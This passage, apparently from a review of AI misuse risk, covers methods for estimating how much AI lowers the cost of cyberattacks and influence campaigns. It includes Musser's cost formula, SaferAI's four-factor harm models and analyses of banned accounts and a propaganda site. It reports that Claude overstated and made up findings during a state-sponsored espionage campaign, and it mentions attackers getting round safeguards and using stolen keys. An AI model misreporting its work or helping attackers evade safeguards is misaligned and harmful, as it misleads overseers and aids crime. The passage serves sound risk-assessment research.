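### Google DeepMind's search for the costly stages

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to turn the argument about cost into a test for cyberattacks. Their framework has four stages:

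1. Collect a "basket" of typical attacks. They reviewed over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with other incident records, and chose seven types, including phishing and ransomware.
2. Divide each attack into phases and find the bottlenecks, the phases that cost people the most time, effort or knowledge, or are hardest to repeat on a large scale. For this they used timelines of past breaches and experts' estimates of relative cost.
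3. Test whether a model makes those phases cheaper, for example by finishing sooner, succeeding more often or requiring less knowledge from its user.
4. Combine the results into a score for how much the model lowers the cost of the whole attack.

The framework tracks the cost of a basket of typical attacks instead of one skill, much as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a typical week's shopping.

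Bottlenecks matter because AI can't save more time or money in a phase than attackers already spend on it. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours of skilled work, with 80 in one phase and 5 in another. If AI does the 5-hour phase instantly, the attack still takes 95 hours, and a team can carry out about 5% more attacks. If AI instead cuts the 80-hour phase to 8 hours, the attack takes 28 hours, and the team can carry out more than three and a half times as many. Most of the remaining time is then spent in phases that used to be minor, so evaluators have to look for the bottleneck again.

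Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges aimed at the bottlenecks. It solved 11: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection, 30% on developing malicious software, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting flaws. They concluded that AI mainly gave attackers speed and scale, not breakthrough abilities.

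These results are now out of date. The test also allowed only 30 commands per challenge, and AISI later found that models get much further with larger budgets. A more lasting problem is that the main results are solve rates, which don't show how much time or money the model would save an attacker. The framework was meant to measure those savings, but to do so, evaluators would also have to record how much time and money each phase takes with and without the model, including failed attempts.

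### An early estimate for influence campaigns

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) directly compares the cost of a conventional campaign, in which people write short social media posts, with that of an AI-assisted one, in which a model writes drafts and people check them. It uses wide ranges because little information about such campaigns is public.

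| Assumption | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Writers' hourly pay | $1.41 to $9.53 | Reports and job adverts from Russian operations |
| Posts written per hour | 5 to 25 | Reports on Russian operations |
| Speed of checking, relative to writing | 2 to 10 times | Studies of programmers using AI |
| Cost of model use per draft | $0.0006 to $0.024 | Commercial prices, with a margin for people running their own models |

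If w is the hourly wage, L the number of posts a person writes per hour, a the speed of checking relative to writing, m the cost of model use per draft and p the share of drafts that are usable, AI saves money when

(w ÷ (a × L) + m) ÷ p < w ÷ L.

AI saves a campaign money when a usable AI draft costs less than a post written by a person. The cost of a usable draft is the cost of producing and checking one draft, divided by p, the share of drafts that are usable, because the campaign also pays for the drafts it rejects. Model use costs so little that AI saves money roughly when a > 1 ÷ p, where a is how many times as fast checking is as writing. If checking is four times as fast, AI saves money when more than about one draft in four is usable.

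Musser drew 10,000 random combinations from the ranges and found that, on average, AI became worthwhile once 25% of its drafts were usable (95% interval 12% to 51%). If 75% were usable, a campaign of 10 million posts would save about $3 million, or two thirds of its writing costs. The interval for that saving is $430,000 to $9.4 million, so the estimate is better evidence that the saving would be substantial than of its exact size.

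Musser also estimated the effect of a company monitoring for propagandists and closing their accounts, assuming that each closure meant half an hour to two hours of extra work for them. The company would have to detect about 4% of outputs to make its model not worth using. But the effect of its safeguards depends on what else is available. If propagandists could switch to an open model that was almost as good, with 70% of drafts usable, monitoring would add at most about $740,000 to the cost of the campaign.

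Even with AI, most of the cost was people's time. Musser estimated that a post written by a person cost 44 cents on average, and a fully automated one about 1 cent. Better models can therefore still save money by removing the need for people to check posts, but further cuts in the price of using a model would save almost nothing.

The estimate covers only the cost of writing. Musser notes that maintaining a network of fake accounts often costs more than producing the posts. If writing made up 20% of a campaign's budget, cutting that cost by two thirds would reduce the total by only 13%. The model also counts posts, not readers or changed opinions, so it can't show how much more influence the money would buy.

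### What capability tests omit

Lukošiūtė and Swanda object that researchers often treat success on a cyber benchmark as direct evidence of risk. A benchmark score usually doesn't show whether using the model is cheaper than criminals' current methods, whether beginners could use it, or whether it would allow attacks on many targets at once.

As an illustration, Lukošiūtė and Swanda put 100 technical questions of the kind an attacker might ask to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models answered at least 90% of the questions, and between 33% and 55% of their answers were correct. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate because a chatbot that answers questions saves a skilled attacker some time but doesn't allow a dramatic increase in scale. They based this rating on their judgement of chatbots and did not calculate it from criminals' costs. They warned that the rating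 could change with better models or with tools that automated more of the work, as agents now do.

Some researchers recommend that evaluators report costs alongside scores, and cite a 2024 finding by METR that AI cost about a thirtieth as much as human labour on tasks both could complete. This comparison leaves out the tasks AI failed. An attacker doesn't know in advance which tasks those are, so the real saving would be smaller.

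Lukošiūtė and Swanda also discuss the counterargument that nobody can reliably predict which abilities criminals will adopt. If so, a cheap, broad capability test may be useful as an early warning, even if it is weak evidence of current harm. They accept that risk assessments will miss things, but think researchers with limited time still have to set priorities.

### What a price per run leaves out

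Agents solved RAND's hacking challenges for under US$20, and Squire's simulated scam cost 2.5 cents per payment. Prices like these cover little beyond the use of the model.

| Cost to the criminal | What published analyses say about it |
|---|---|
| Failed runs | In Squire's test, the cost per payment ranged from under half a cent to about 13 cents, depending partly on how often the buyer paid |
| Human checking | In Musser's estimate, this cost far more than the model |
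| Accounts and infrastructure | Squire left out marketplace listings and accounts that survive moderation |
| Detection | Musser counted the work of replacing closed accounts, but not the risk of arrest |
| Moving stolen money | Herley notes that emptying bank accounts requires recruiting and managing "mules", people who pass the money on |

Evaluators can account for failed runs by dividing the price of a run by the success rate. A $10 run that works one time in five costs $50 per success. But this assumes that a failed run has no consequences beyond its price. On a real network or marketplace, a failed attempt may also alert the defenders or lose the criminal an account, which makes the next attempt more expensive.

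Defenders' costs are falling too. Herley suggested wasting scammers' time with people who pretend to be interested, since this makes real victims harder to find. Volunteers used to do this by hand, and AI can now do it in bulk. SC Media's *Black Hat, Phishing, AI benefits/risks* reported in August 2026 that a security company's AI personas had held over 1,000 conversations with scammers that lasted seven or eight days on average. In *The Imitation Game* (2025), researchers used a similar system to engage 53 sellers of illicit services on Telegram.

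Scambaiting, in which an AI model poses as a victim to waste a scammer's time, works best against human scammers. If the scammer also uses a model, a week of wasted conversation costs the scammer very little, but it may still reveal information such as the account where the scammer wants the money sent. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) models this as a contest in which the defender tries to keep the scammer talking long enough to reveal such details, while the scammer tries to screen out fake victims.

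*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) describes a race between attackers who search for a software flaw and defenders who try to find and repair it first. Attackers give up when the defenders' rate of discovery multiplied by their rate of repair passes a threshold. Halving the attackers' costs doubles that threshold, so defenders would have to become about 41% faster at both tasks to keep attackers away. In the model, attackers may also search harder at first as defenders improve, even while the chance of a break-in falls, so a rise in attempts doesn't prove that defenders are losing.

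### When savings don't produce more crimes

Suppose a fraud group can start 1,000 conversations a week, has enough workers to persuade 50 people to pay, and can receive 20 payments before banks close its accounts. If AI lets the same workers persuade 500 people, the group still completes only 20 frauds. Writing the opening messages faster wouldn't raise that number either. The number of completed frauds rises only if the group finds more accounts or the banks take longer to close them.

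The harm could still grow. If 500 victims are willing to pay but the group can process only 20 payments, it can choose the 20 victims with the most money. Murray and colleagues would call this target uplift, and a count of completed frauds would not show it. The group might also dismiss most of its workers and keep the savings. AI would then make the crime more profitable without adding victims.

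There is some evidence that writing wasn't the main constraint on phishing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda report that the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web addresses. Its counts then seemed stable through the third quarter of 2024. If losing free addresses reduced phishing more than free AI writing increased it, addresses were probably the scarcer resource. But Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that criminals may be adopting AI gradually, in which case a rise would come later.

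The labour required does seem to have limited some schemes. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime communities, found that people used language models and image generators mainly for low-level fraud and get-rich-quick schemes, not for hacking. They typically repeated something that earned very little each time until the earnings added up, often to only a few hundred dollars a week.

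## Turning test results into estimates of expected harm

Test scores, success rates and prices come in different units, so nobody can add them together or compare them with the losses a society will accept. A risk model converts them into one quantity, such as the money victims lose in an average year. In 2025, Murray and colleagues, a group led by the AI risk organisation SaferAI, built such models for nine cyberattacks. They broke the results down into efficacy, volume and target uplift.

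### Four factors multiplied together

Each model multiplies four factors:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 attackers make 10 attempts each, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $10,000. The attackers make 1,000 attempts, succeed 50 times and cause $500,000 in losses. The table repeats this calculation with an AI model that changes three of the four factors.

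| Invented figures | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 6% | 1.2 |
| Damage per success | $10,000 | $10,000 | 1 |
| Expected harm per year | $500,000 | $1.44 million | 2.88 |

AI adds $940,000 a year here, mostly by increasing the number of attempts, which rises by a factor of 2.4, while the success rate rises by a factor of only 1.2. To estimate how much each factor contributes, Murray and colleagues compare the logarithms of the ratios, because the logarithms add where the ratios multiply. By that measure, the extra attempts per attacker account for 66% of the increase, and the extra attackers and higher success rate account for 17% each.

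Because the factors are multiplied, modest increases in each can produce a large increase in losses. If AI raised all four factors by 50%, no single test result would look alarming, but losses would be about five times as high.

### Nine attacks in a world without AI

There are too many kinds of attack to model them all. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) count 560 combinations of attacker, target and method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. The cyber study kept nine, favouring attacks that were common in the past, realistic for the attacker, and likely to benefit from AI.

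| Attackers | Attacks modelled |
|---|---|
| Amateurs with up to $1,000 | Phishing a company and redirecting an invoice payment |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Stealing data with bought passwords; phishing for passwords to sell |
| Crime groups of about ten with about $1 million | Flooding a website with traffic; ransomware against smaller companies; ransomware against large companies |
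| Leading state-level teams | Sabotaging a regional electricity network; sabotaging a major one |
| A top state's highest-priority unit | Stealing designs from a weapons maker |

The researchers then estimated each factor for a world in which attackers get negligible help from AI. For ransomware against smaller companies, they assumed that 10 groups each make 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million in damage per success, for total damage of $102 million a year.

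These inputs are uncertain because criminals don't publish their failures and many victims keep quiet. Two companies that track ransomware found that about 30% of victims pay, while a survey by the security firm Sophos found that 56% had paid and got their data back. Sophos also reported an average payment of $106,000 for companies of the relevant size. Murray and colleagues multiplied this by about five, apparently treating it as a median that understated the mean. If $106,000 was already the mean, the estimated damage per successful attack falls from $815,000 to about $682,000, and the total falls by 16%. A fivefold error in the number of groups would change the total fivefold.

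The researchers checked their figures against the ransoms criminals are known to collect. Scaled up to everyone they think carries out such attacks, the model implies about $600 million a year in ransoms, against an estimated $813 million worldwide in 2024. This is a useful check on the product of attempts, success rate and ransom, but not on each factor separately, because twice as many attempts with half the chance of success would give the same total. It also doesn't test the number of groups, which cancels out when the researchers scale up the total.

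An expert also reviewed each baseline. To test one reviewer, Murray and colleagues falsified three of twelve probabilities and the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test involved only one person and three errors. It also covered only the baseline, where an expert can draw on past cases, and not the estimates of what AI will change.

The uncertainty is larger still for cybercrime as a whole. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. The larger figure includes spending on defence, while the smaller one covers only reported losses. A model could start from either figure, and the choice could change its answer by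 a factor of about 30.

### The chance of passing every stage

An attack succeeds only if the attackers pass every necessary stage, so the model multiplies the probabilities of the stages:

P(success) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × P(stage 3 | stages 1 and 2) × …

The vertical bar means "given". The second term is the chance of passing stage 2 among attackers who have already passed stage 1. This may be much higher than the chance among all attackers, because those who pass stage 1 tend to be more skilled or to have found an easier target. For example, if half of all attackers can pass stage 1 and the same half can pass stage 2, then 50% pass both. Multiplying the two overall rates would wrongly give 25%.

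In the ransomware model, the baseline chance is 60% for breaking in, 50% for running malicious software, 70% for gaining extra privileges, 65% for spreading through the network and 80% for the final encryption. Multiplied together, these give 11%. Four easier stages, such as copying the data out, lower the overall chance to 6.4%.

Attackers sometimes have two ways to complete a stage and need only one to work. If phishing succeeds 30% of the time, exploiting a software flaw works 20% of the time, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%.

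The model treats each stage as passed or failed, which doesn't always match how criminals earn money. In the model, an attack succeeds only if the attackers both steal and encrypt the data. But the ransomware group Cl0p, which used to do both, increasingly just steals the data and threatens to publish it. The model would count such an attack as a failure even if the victim paid.

### From benchmark scores to numbers of attackers

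To estimate how AI changes each factor, Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks. Cybench consists of exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The researchers matched each factor with one benchmark and picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. They then asked experts what the factor would be if a given task were the hardest a model could reliably solve and the attackers had full access to that model.

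Each answer consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two values. Each expert gave 50 answers, one for each of ten factors in each of five tasks. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine answered alone, discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by experienced forecasters, and then answered again.

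In discussion, the experts disagreed about questions that a benchmark can't settle. Some expected AI to bring in new ransomware groups. Others replied that technical skill isn't the main barrier, since the ransomware supplier LockBit had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. The experts also disagreed about whether a model that is good at hacking would be any better at negotiating a ransom.

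The panel had only nine experts, and some of their answers look like mistakes. One expert gave a value a third of the baseline, seemingly without noticing the baseline, and another gave the same estimate no matter how difficult the task was. Each expert's answer counts for a ninth of the final result, so one careless answer can change it noticeably.

Placing a real model on this scale requires another approximation, because models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. OpenAI's Codex agent, running o3, solved five of BountyBench's 47 tasks in the hardest mode. The researchers had ranked the tasks from easiest to hardest, and these five were 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. They added up the five ranks and concluded that the agent was equivalent to one that solves the 14 easiest tasks, although it had failed 12 of those 14.

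The link between benchmark results and crime is weakest where the task involves people. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, yet the researchers had to use one or the other to estimate every factor, including those for phishing. They used Cybench for the size of the ransom because some of its exercises involve cryptography, but acknowledged that ransom payments probably have little to do with either benchmark.

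### Simulated experts and repeated sampling

The human panel took a lot of expert time and covered only one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values. Sonnet 4.5's Cybench score also represented the AI of the time, so the model was in effect estimating the danger of a model like itself.

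The researchers then turned each expert's best guess and range for each factor into a probability curve. They combined these using Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. In each of 100,000 runs, they picked one expert at random, drew a value from each of that expert's curves and multiplied the values. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate is.

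Taking all the values from the same expert changes the estimate. Suppose one expert expects 150 attackers, 30 attempts each and 8% success, while another expects 100 attackers, 12 attempts each and 5% success. At $10,000 per success, their totals are $3.6 million and $600,000, which average $2.1 million. Averaging each factor first would give about $1.7 million, because it ignores that one expert gave all the high numbers.

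The table shows the result for ransomware against smaller companies, based on the simulated experts. The ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

| Factor | Best guess without AI | Range with the AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 4 to 58 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 71 to 588 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 0.4% to 15% |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $280,000 to $1.8 million |
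| Expected harm per year | $102 million | $9 million to $1.75 billion |

The top of the final range is about 200 times the bottom. Much of the range lies below the baseline's best guess of $102 million, so it must partly reflect uncertainty about how much ransomware crime there is, as well as about AI. The most likely total with AI is about $103 million, almost the same as the baseline, though the comparison is rough because the baseline figure comes from simply multiplying best guesses together. The researchers measure uplift by comparing averages, and a minority of very high totals pulls the average up.

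Even this range covers only uncertainty about the average year. A single catastrophic attack could cost far more, and Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such events separately because people are bad at allowing for them when estimating an average.

### Uplift in seven of nine scenarios

Expected harm with the AI of October 2025 was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimates rose again at a higher level of capability, where a model can do almost everything in both benchmarks. AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

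| Form of uplift | Results with the AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Efficacy | Higher success rates in seven scenarios, but not for espionage or data theft with bought passwords |
| Volume | Largest for phishing and for data theft with bought passwords; fewer attacks for espionage |
| Target | No clear sign for ransomware; mixed signs for electricity networks |

For target uplift, the researchers compared attacks on small and large victims. AI led more ransomware groups to attack smaller companies, but hardly any more to attack large ones. With electricity networks, AI drew more attackers to the large targets, but successful attacks rose less on large targets than on small ones.

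Estimated harm fell in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought current AI might mislead or hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But part of the fall came from how they expressed uncertainty. Suppose that without AI, damage is $1 million in nine cases out of ten and $20 million in the tenth, for an average of $2.9 million. An estimator who raises the typical figure to $1.1 million to account for AI, but forgets the tenth case, cuts the average by more than half. The simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. If they also did this in the other seven scenarios, the models may understate uplift there too.

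The largest increase was for phishing, where the simulated experts cited AI's help with researching victims and writing personal emails. This fits the experiments in which personalised AI emails got more clicks than standard ones. But the benchmarks don't test either task, so the estimate comes mainly from Sonnet 4.5's prior assumptions about phishing.

### Where people and simulated experts differed

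Human and simulated experts both assessed only one scenario. In it, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps compound because the estimates are multiplied together to calculate total harm. If the simulated experts put attackers, attempts and damage each at half the human figure, their total is an eighth of the human total. In the study, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

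The agreement on probabilities is weaker evidence than it seems. If attackers already pass a stage 60% of the time, their success rate can rise by at most two thirds, which leaves little room for disagreement. The number of attackers has no comparable limit, so there is more room to disagree about it.

The gap also casts doubt on one of the study's more surprising findings, that attempts per attacker were not the main source of change in any scenario. This finding conflicts with the argument that AI matters mainly because it lets criminals do more. The simulated experts explained that police attention and a lack of infrastructure would hold attackers back, and they may be right. But they also tended to give lower estimates than people did for quantities like this, and nobody knows which group was closer to the truth.

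### Defenders and other missing dependencies

The models leave out any response by defenders. Murray and colleagues justify this by arguing that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders, but a response could change the estimate a great deal. In the first example, AI doubled the attempts per attacker and raised the success rate to 6%. If the extra attempts made the attacks easier to recognise, and the rate fell to 3% instead, the total would be $720,000 rather than $1.44 million.

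More attempts could change the success rate, and a higher success rate could attract more attackers. The models assume that such links don't exist, except for those between the stages of an attack and those that the benchmark score captures. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) says this kind of assumption is rarely justified. The paper drew on a workshop with 22 experts and shares some authors with the SaferAI study. Dropping the assumption takes a lot of work, though, because someone has to estimate each link, and five factors have 10 possible pairwise links while ten factors have 45.

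*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes a different structure, a network of linked causes in which defences can appear alongside attacks.

 

Jackson and colleagues point out that the standard form of such a network can't represent a loop in which attackers and defenders respond to each other, and that it needs many more estimates as it grows.

The models also assume that every attacker has unrestricted access to the AI. If only 30% of them could get around the safeguards or run an equally good open model, a rough correction would cut the $940,000 of added harm in the first example to $282,000. The results are therefore estimates of the harm AI could add if every attacker used it fully, not forecasts of next year's losses.

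### What has changed since October 2025

The SaferAI study used October 2025 as its baseline for current AI, when Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted. By July 2026, the best score was about 93%, so Anterola and colleagues dropped Cybench as too easy. AI has now reached the level on Cybench that the study treated as a future possibility. Once models can solve the hardest task, the benchmark also can't be used to distinguish a model that barely solves it from a far more capable one, and the experts gave no estimates for capabilities beyond that task.

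Anterola and colleagues kept the four-factor approach but merged attackers and attempts into one number. They took their evidence of capability from The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated network. Estimating harm from a test of a whole attack takes less guesswork than estimating it from a set of puzzles, but the success rate comes from a network without active defenders. OpenAI's newest models have also since beaten AISI's harder test in every completed run, so this test may not stay useful for long either.

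Anterola and colleagues' central assumptions imply that a model like Claude Mythos Preview, if open to the public, would add roughly $67 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime. This figure changes in proportion to the $500 billion starting point, so starting from $100 billion gives about $13 billion, and starting from $1 trillion gives about $133 billion. Even this tenfold range is too narrow, because they describe the other inputs as their own illustrative assumptions.

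The baseline is also getting harder to measure. Jackson and colleagues expect attacks that involved no AI to become increasingly difficult to find, because criminals use AI in ways that leave no obvious trace. They suggest researchers may then be able to estimate uplift only by running trials with recruited participants.

### The case for publishing uncertain numbers

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They publish them anyway because explicit numbers show where experts disagree. Two people can both call a risk "significant" without noticing that one means twice the harm and the other fifty times. Someone who thinks 10 ransomware groups is too few can replace that number and see how the total changes. The researchers also point out that nuclear power and aviation took decades to develop their risk assessment methods.

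Numerical estimates can also be proved wrong, unlike vague verbal ones. Murray and colleagues say that one of their models predicts a substantial rise in ransomware attacks per group once AI masters BountyBench, large enough for security companies to notice. If no rise appeared, that would count against the model, though defences and policing will also have changed by then. They also want to register predictions before uplift trials begin, which would be a cleaner test.

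For now, the SaferAI researchers think the results can help with relative questions, such as which stage of an attack to defend first. This is reasonable within one scenario. Rankings across scenarios are less reliable because the simulated experts' narrow ranges lower the average most where the baseline was most lopsided. This could change the order.

### Extending the method to fraud and manipulation

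One of the nine scenarios is already a fraud, in which an amateur gets into a company's email, alters the details on a genuine invoice and receives the payment. In a real case the researchers cite, a man posing as a construction company worker diverted $470,000 this way.

The same four factors would fit other frauds, and phishing experiments could replace some of the guesswork about whether people click. Estimates for the later stages would still depend on judgement, because nobody has measured how often a click leads to a loss. A fraud model would also need capacity limits, such as how many payments a group can receive before banks close its accounts. Without them, multiplying the factors could greatly overstate the harm.

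Murray and colleagues expect their method to work for harmful manipulation too, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. They argue that these risks share three features: someone who acts, a sequence of steps, and measurable harm. The third is doubtful for manipulation. A model could estimate how many supporters a campaign gains by multiplying the number of people contacted, the share who talk to the chatbot, the chance of persuading each one and the share of the effect that lasts. But there are no crime statistics for converting that number into harm.

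Experts can rate such harms without putting a price on them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to estimate how severe the harm from various AI risks would be over five years, from negligible to catastrophic, in areas including democratic norms and financial loss. One careless answer affects the results of a panel that size less than it would affect those of a panel of nine. But a severity rating doesn't separate the number of people reached from the chance of persuading each one, so it can't show which of the two a new model would change.

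## What records of real misuse can show

Researchers can check a forecast of harm only against real crimes. AI companies describe some of the users they ban, police and banks add up losses, and security firms count software flaws. These records cover real criminals and victims, which controlled trials can't. But nobody assigned the criminals to work with or without AI, so the records don't show what would have happened without it.

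### 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned more accounts than this, but the researchers chose those with enough detail to match the user's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. They gave each account a three-part risk score out of 100.

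| Part of the score | Maximum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | The user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 35 | How far the model could help with the request, and the type of product used |
| Impact | 30 | Actual or potential consequences of AI's part in the operation |

The share of the accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think this suggests that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily.

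Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If each half-year contained about 416 accounts, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 7 percentage points. But the score could rise without any change in what attackers achieve. Part of it depends on what the model can do, so a better model could raise a user's score for the same request. Claude also grades each user's skill from their prompts and tools, so a beginner with good ready-made tools may look like an expert.

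Counting the accounts above a cut-off can also make a modest shift in scores look large. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), a 6-point rise in the average would increase the share above the cut-off from 33% to 56%.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may also have contributed to the rise. If Anthropic's investigators became better at spotting people working inside a victim's network, those people would make up more of the bans even if they had not become more common. How accounts were selected could have a similar effect, since someone who uses Claude throughout an attack probably leaves a more detailed record than someone who asks for one piece of code.

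Even with perfect detection and a fixed score, the analysis would measure how people use the model, not how much it helps them. A skilled attacker who breaks into ten companies with Claude could score very highly even if they would have broken into all ten without it. A beginner who breaks into one small company, and would otherwise have failed, may score much lower despite gaining more from the model. Guru and colleagues write about which users get the most "uplift", but they base this on the risk score, which includes no estimate of what anyone would have done without AI.

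The most suggestive evidence from records of real misuse concerns beginners. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users used about 16 different techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. A beginner without AI would probably attempt far fewer. But the analysis doesn't include beginners without AI for comparison, and a list of techniques doesn't show which ones worked.

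The data are more useful for showing where attackers use AI. About two thirds of the accounts (560) used Claude to write malicious software, while only 54 used it to move through a victim's network. AISI's tests show that later models can move through networks well, so risk estimates based on every attacker making full use of the latest AI may overstate the harm for now. The trends are harder to interpret. AI-assisted phishing became 8.6% less common between the two half-years, which could mean criminals had less use for it or had moved that work to a cheaper model elsewhere.

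### What one company can't see

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes people who switched between models from different providers. A ban may therefore end an operation, or only move it to another provider, where the company can't see it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (February 2026) reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user also had it edit status reports about a much wider set of operations, which is how OpenAI learned of them.

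Some attackers don't have accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a political hacker who ran a campaign for a month on access keys stolen from paying customers. The activity appeared under the customers' names, and the customers paid for it. The price of using a model doesn't deter attackers who use stolen keys, and a count of banned accounts could miss them.

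Unlike the account analysis, this report is an explicit attempt to measure uplift, based on the speed, scale and depth of each operation. The political hacker, working alone, got inside at least 14 of 42 target organisations. In another case, criminals went from one stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic judges that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

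That may well be right, but it's an expert's estimate of what would have happened without AI, with no measured comparison. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable and says they aren't typical. A fairer test might follow one criminal group over time. Some users in the report appear to belong to ShinyHunters, a group already known for large data thefts, so investigators could compare how many victims it reached per month before and after it adopted AI.

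### How much of an attack AI carried out

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the number and pace of requests and on patterns of activity. At its peak, the operation made several requests per second, far more than a person could type.

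The pace is good evidence of automation, but the percentage depends on what counts as work. In the report's two timed examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and two to six hours, while people spent between 2 and 20 minutes reviewing the results. People contributed only about 3 to 5% of the time in these examples, but their share of the decisions would be much larger, since they chose the targets and approved each major step. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reported that outside security specialists were sceptical of the figure.

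If AI did 80 to 90% of the work and replaced human work hour for hour, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. It probably replaced less human work than that, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, so some of its work was worthless and people had to check the rest. Nobody outside the group knows how many organisations the group would have attacked without AI.

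### A propaganda site before and after AI

A propaganda site called DC Weekly provides a rare before-and-after comparison from outside the laboratory. The site posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023, its operators copied articles from other sites almost word for word. Then they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles with a political slant. Researchers could date the change to about 20 September because the operators published some of the model's notes along with the text.

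Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, collected 22,889 articles that a propaganda site published from April to November 2023. After the site switched to using generative AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles per day as in the busier period before the switch. Output had dropped sharply in the two months before the switch, so comparing against those months would have made the increase look larger.

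AI may not have caused the whole increase. Wack and colleagues say they can't rule out that the operation changed in other ways at the same time. The 7 October attack on Israel also came less than three weeks after the switch and gave every news site more to publish. A similar site that kept copying articles throughout would have helped separate these causes.

The increase in output with AI is also slightly odd, because copying an article takes very little work. It may have happened because AI did more than rewrite articles. AI also scored them for importance, which probably helped the operators choose what to publish, and it let them use mainstream sources such as Fox News, whose articles didn't already have the slant they wanted.

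Wack and colleagues report that topics became more diverse, with their measure rising from 0.29 to 0.45. They call this almost double, but it is an increase of 55%. The measure is an average of how many topics each article mixes. A site with one article on each of a hundred subjects would score very low, so the result doesn't directly show that the site as a whole covered more topics.

To test persuasiveness, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Articles from both periods increased agreement with their main claims. The older ones did so slightly more, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Ratings of the site's credibility differed by 1.2 points on a 100-point scale, and the published statistics make a true difference of more than about 5 points unlikely. This is fairly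 strong evidence that the two sets of articles made the site seem about equally credible, but both sets were small, and other articles might have given a different result.

The comparison is between AI rewriting and copied journalism, so it doesn't show how AI compares with propagandists who write their own material. The earlier copying also makes the volume hard to interpret. The totals imply that DC Weekly published roughly 500 articles a week before the switch and 1,200 after. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that Russia's Internet Research Agency employed 400 people in 2016 and produced almost 1,000 items a week at its height. DC Weekly had reached about half the agency's peak output by copying, before it used AI.

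The study also doesn't measure how many people read the extra articles. The site's greatest known success was a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people shared it, including members of the US Congress. Wack and colleagues think the many rewritten news articles mainly served to make the site look real enough to carry stories like that one.

### Campaigns that used AI for office work

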